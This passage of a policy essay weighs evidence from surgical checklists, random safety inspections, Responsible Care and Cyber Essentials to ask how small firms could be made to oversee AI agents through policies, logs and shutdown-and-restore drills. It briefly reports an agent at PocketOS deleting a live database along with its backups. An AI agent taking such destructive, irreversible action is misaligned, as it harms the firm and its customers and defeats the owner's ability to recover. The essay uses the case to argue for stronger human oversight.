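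Owners also have to score themselves accurately. Iacovone and colleagues report that Colombian firms scored 2.50 out of 5 on average in the World Management Survey, while their managers rated them 3.76. American managers were closer, rating their firms 3.57 against an actual score of 3.32. Owners could make the same error when answering "Do you have effective human oversight of AI?" They are less likely to misjudge a specific question such as "Who can switch off the agent on a Saturday, and when did they last try it?" A self-assessment costs so little that it is worth offering even if it changes only a few firms, as long as a government doesn't treat it as a substitute for more expensive help.

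### Safety specialists in ordinary firms

The essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* proposes that firms using AI employ their own safety specialists, which would be more lasting than advice. The trials give this idea some indirect support. In the Indian plants, good practice often depended on one manager and disappeared when that manager left. In Italy, it lasted where the trained managers stayed and did not reach firms that none of them joined. If knowledge travels mainly with people, someone who leaves a bank's agent team for a regional wholesaler may spread more safe practice than a published manual.

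Doing this everywhere would be expensive. By the essay's staffing ratio, 100,000 firms with 30 employees each would need 30,000 to 45,000 specialists. At $100,000 per specialist, they would cost $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, whereas the Mexican programme would cost $1.19 billion once. Even if three firms shared one specialist, each would pay over $30,000 a year, more than most firms would spend to supervise one invoicing agent.

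Specialists would therefore go first to firms whose agents can do the most damage, and to the software suppliers, accountants and managed-service companies that look after many small firms. A specialist from an AI laboratory would understand prompt injection better than anyone at the wholesaler, but would have to learn from the bookkeeper how suppliers normally change their bank details. Firms would also have to plan for the specialist's departure. When plant managers left the Indian firms, their successors kept the maintenance schedules but dropped many of the meetings. A firm whose specialist resigns may likewise keep the agent's restricted account but stop doing the weekly checks.

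## Whether required practices change conduct or only paperwork

Owners who would never sign up for a course may still act if a law, an insurer or a customer requires it. But a requirement can make work safer or only produce paperwork, and nobody has yet measured which happens with AI agents. Hospitals, factories and chemical companies have had required safety practices for much longer, and researchers have compared what these organisations reported with deaths, injuries and pollution.

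### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check, for instance, that they have the right patient and that no sponge is missing. The checks take about two minutes and are easy to skip.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

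The hospitals got much more than written instructions. A local investigator led the project, managers had to support it, and the researchers visited each site and told staff where care fell short. A full-time data collector at each hospital tracked patient outcomes. Even so, teams completed all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance.

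Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Bryce Taylor, formerly surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, and three colleagues don't believe that figure. In *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, published by Longwoods, they point out that nobody audited the reports, and recall surgeons who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. They also argue that Urbach and colleagues measured the results too early, and that including so many minor operations would hide any benefit in risky ones.

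Taylor and another of the four had worked on the eight-hospital study, so they had a stake in the checklist. But Urbach and colleagues also suspect poor compliance. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, but the comparison is unfair because a team may skip the checklist when a patient is already dying. Observers in Colorado also found that surgical teams often did not fully comply, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

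The objection about minor operations is weaker. Urbach and colleagues looked separately at emergency patients and at patients who stayed in hospital. The death rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12% in the first group and from 1.71% to 1.58% in the second. These relative falls of 9% and 8% are about the same as for all patients, but either could be due to chance.

The Ontario result also does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The data are consistent with anything from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, which excludes a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals. Taylor and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say, with "93% confidence", that 70 people died because hospitals had not used the checklist. They misread the statistics, which show that a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the checklist did nothing, not that there is a 93% probability that it saved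 lives.

Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. Even so, the gap most likely arose because the eight hospitals changed how staff worked, with training and observation, while many in Ontario only added a form. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety programme.

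### Random inspections

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. The firms had about 34 employees on average, close to the size of the catering wholesaler.

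Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison firms. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported signs that the improvement lasted at least five years. Among the inspected firms, 4.4% had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effect on employment ranged from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely.

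The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller records, so a firm's log can list more injuries even as its workplace gets safer. The main weakness is that the researchers did not have the full list of firms in the lottery and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. A U.S. Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

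A federal programme later used a proper lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The 4% estimate is probably too low, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that were not selected.

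An inspector can see an unguarded machine, fine the owner and order them to fix it. The visit may also work partly as advice, since Levine notes that firms learn about hazards from inspectors. Either way, the effect is modest, and most injuries still happened.

Inspections are fairly cheap, though. The federal ones cost the agency about $3,400 each. For the earlier example of an owner with $200,000 in assets, a fine would work only if inspectors visited more than 7.5% of such firms a year. For 100,000 firms, that is 7,500 visits, or about $26 million a year at the same price. This is less than the one-off cost of any of the advice programmes. However, it leaves out what firms spend on complying, and inspectors who understand AI agents may be expensive.

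### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's reputation collapsed after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. In 1989 its main trade association started Responsible Care, an attempt to improve the industry without inspectors, and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The codes required members to have a plan for reducing waste, for example, but not to reduce it to any particular level.

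*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, using data on about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It measured the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was and adjusted for plant size and product type. Members polluted more than similar firms to begin with, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, found no clear difference. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it did harm.

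A firm with a poor record had a good reason to join, because membership made it look like everyone else. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

From 2005, the association required every member to pass an independent audit and renew its certificate every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that this had no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

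One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, not emissions or accident rates. A plant could have a complete system for setting targets and still set easy ones. By then, government rules also required much of what the programme did, so the audits may have added little.

The early programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), an earlier version of Li and colleagues' study, cites Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), who found fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest, whether or not anyone audits them. That would explain the difference, because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Voluntary rules for AI agents might likewise get firms to keep backups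 without getting them to protect their customers' data.

### Certificates and the firms that seek them

Firms with safety or quality certificates often do better than firms without them, but they may have been better firms already. Levine gives a hypothetical example based on a federal scheme that recognises safe workplaces. In it, 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the scheme's methods, which have no effect. After two years, some firms will have had fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, because the scheme requires a below-average injury rate. Its members will then be safer than their industry, and safer than they used to be, although the scheme has prevented no injuries.

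Li and colleagues cite research by King and Lenox in which plants certified to ISO 9000, the international family of standards for quality management, polluted less than plants without the certificate, although the standards concern quality and not emissions. It is hard to tell whether certification caused the difference. Closer attention to defects may also have reduced waste, but the plants that sought the certificate may already have been well run.

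The evidence on ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, is mixed. Two careful American studies cited by Li and colleagues found that facilities reduced pollution after certification, and one found that certification worked better for early adopters. But Responsible Care's compulsory audits, which drew on ISO 14001, had no clear effect. Paper compliance may explain part of the difference, since King and Lenox warn that firms can adopt a standard without making the effort to carry it out. A certificate may be a sign of real improvement when only keen firms seek one, but stop being a sign once firms need it to keep their customers or their membership.

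Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security certificate, covers five technical controls, including who has access to what and how quickly a firm installs security updates. For the basic level, a firm fills in a self-assessment, which the scheme verifies. According to DSIT, for Cyber Essentials Plus an independent assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. A minister said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that this proves the scheme works.

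Certified organisations are about 12 times less likely to make insurance claims than other firms, but this doesn't prove that the certificate prevents attacks, because they also worry more about them. In a survey of 606 respondents, certified organisations rated their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never been certified, according to Computer Weekly. The certificate may have raised their awareness, but worried firms are also more likely to want one and to take other precautions. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in claims, so the controls probably prevent some attacks, though fewer than the headline figure implies.

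A large British wealth manager asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification, and security incidents fell by around 80%, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. Selection matters less here than when only keen firms seek the certificate, because the request went to the whole network. But the NCSC promotes the scheme, and it gives no comparison with similar businesses over the same period. The case is encouraging and worth a proper study.

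### What the successes have in common

| Practice | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, eight hospitals | Researchers and trained data collectors | Safety steps and harm to patients | Large fall in deaths |
| Checklist, Ontario | The hospitals themselves | Whether staff had completed it | No clear change |
| Workplace inspections | Government inspectors | The workplace | Modest fall in injuries |
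| Responsible Care before 2005 | The companies themselves, later with peer review | Progress on the codes | No faster fall in pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Management practices | No clear change |
| Cyber Essentials Plus, one network | Independent testers | Computer systems | Large fall in incidents, weak evidence |

In the more successful cases, an outsider looked at the work or the workplace. Experience with Responsible Care after 2005 suggests that an outside audit focused mainly on the management system is not enough. This pattern is tentative because there are only six cases, and they differ in many other ways.

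Penalties seem to help but are not always necessary. The eight hospitals faced no fines, though they had volunteered and researchers were watching them. For firms that have not volunteered, King and Lenox conclude that an industry probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. They contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where, after the accident at Three Mile Island, operators set up their own institute to inspect plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown, so operators knew that they could lose their plant if they ignored their peers.

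How quickly an outsider can recognise good practice also matters. An inspector can see within minutes that a machine has no guard, but might have to observe an operating room for a week to learn whether a surgical team takes its stated practices seriously. Requirements for AI agents will work better if inspectors can check compliance as quickly as they can check for a machine guard.

### A policy, a log and a drill

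A regulator, an insurer or the hotel chain might consider requiring firms like the wholesaler to have a written policy on agents, log what their agents do, and hold regular drills in stopping an agent and restoring data.

A written policy is the easiest practice to require and also the easiest to fake, because the owner can download one, change the company's name and file it. Sullivan & Cromwell had a good policy and mandatory training but still filed invented citations. An auditor who asks only whether the policy exists will learn little, as Ontario's ministry did from its hospitals. The policy becomes more useful if the auditor compares it with the permissions on the agent's account. If the policy prohibits the agent from changing bank details but its account allows it to, the firm fails. The comparison takes a few minutes, and account permissions limit the agent whether or not anyone has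 read the policy.

A log does better because the software writes it as the work happens, and it is hard to fake if the supplier stores it where the firm can't edit it. A log can also show that a firm complied with another rule only on paper. If the bookkeeper approved 40 changes of bank details in three minutes, nobody telephoned all 40 suppliers. But requiring a log doesn't make anyone read it. The Mumbai weaving plants kept many records of defects and rarely used them. An inspector could therefore ask the office manager to find a recent mistake in the log and explain what the firm did about it.

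Regulators also have to be careful about what they punish. In the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few very large American factories for poor records, the injury rates reported by factories of that size more than doubled, mostly because they were recording more of their injuries. If a regulator fines firms for every mistake they log, firms will log fewer of them. The regulator should penalise missing or altered logs, and treat honestly recorded mistakes as a sign that the firm is looking for them.

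The drill is the closest equivalent to the machine guard. An inspector picks someone on duty and asks them to switch off the agent. Someone then restores yesterday's invoices to a separate copy, so the test can't damage the live records. The drill either succeeds or fails, and paperwork can't hide that only the outside contractor knows the password or that the last usable backup is from March. Because the inspector chooses the person, the firm has to train more than one, which also helps when staff leave.

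A recovery drill can succeed without testing the right thing. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the live database, yet a simple exercise in restoring a file might have gone perfectly the day before. A useful drill assumes that the agent has deleted everything its login can reach.

If firms only have to report that they held a drill, the requirement will probably do as little as Ontario's checklist did. Visiting every firm would be expensive, but the log could record when someone disabled the agent's account and when the restored copy opened, and an insurer could check those times remotely. The log would not show whether the firm had spent the previous week rehearsing, though the rehearsal would itself do some good.

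Even a perfect drill prepares the wholesaler only for a sudden disaster, not for a wrong discount that nobody notices or a payment to a fraudster. To guard against those, the firm still needs sample checks and telephone calls, which are harder for an outsider to observe. An inspector can verify a few of them by comparing ten invoices with the delivery notes, or by asking three suppliers whether the firm phoned them before changing their details.

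A government that introduced such a requirement could test whether it works by choosing at random which eligible firms to inspect in the first year, as California did. It could keep the full list of eligible firms and compare the losses of inspected and uninspected firms a few years later. It should measure those losses from insurance claims, as the California researchers did, and perhaps from customers' complaints, rather than from the firms' own logs.
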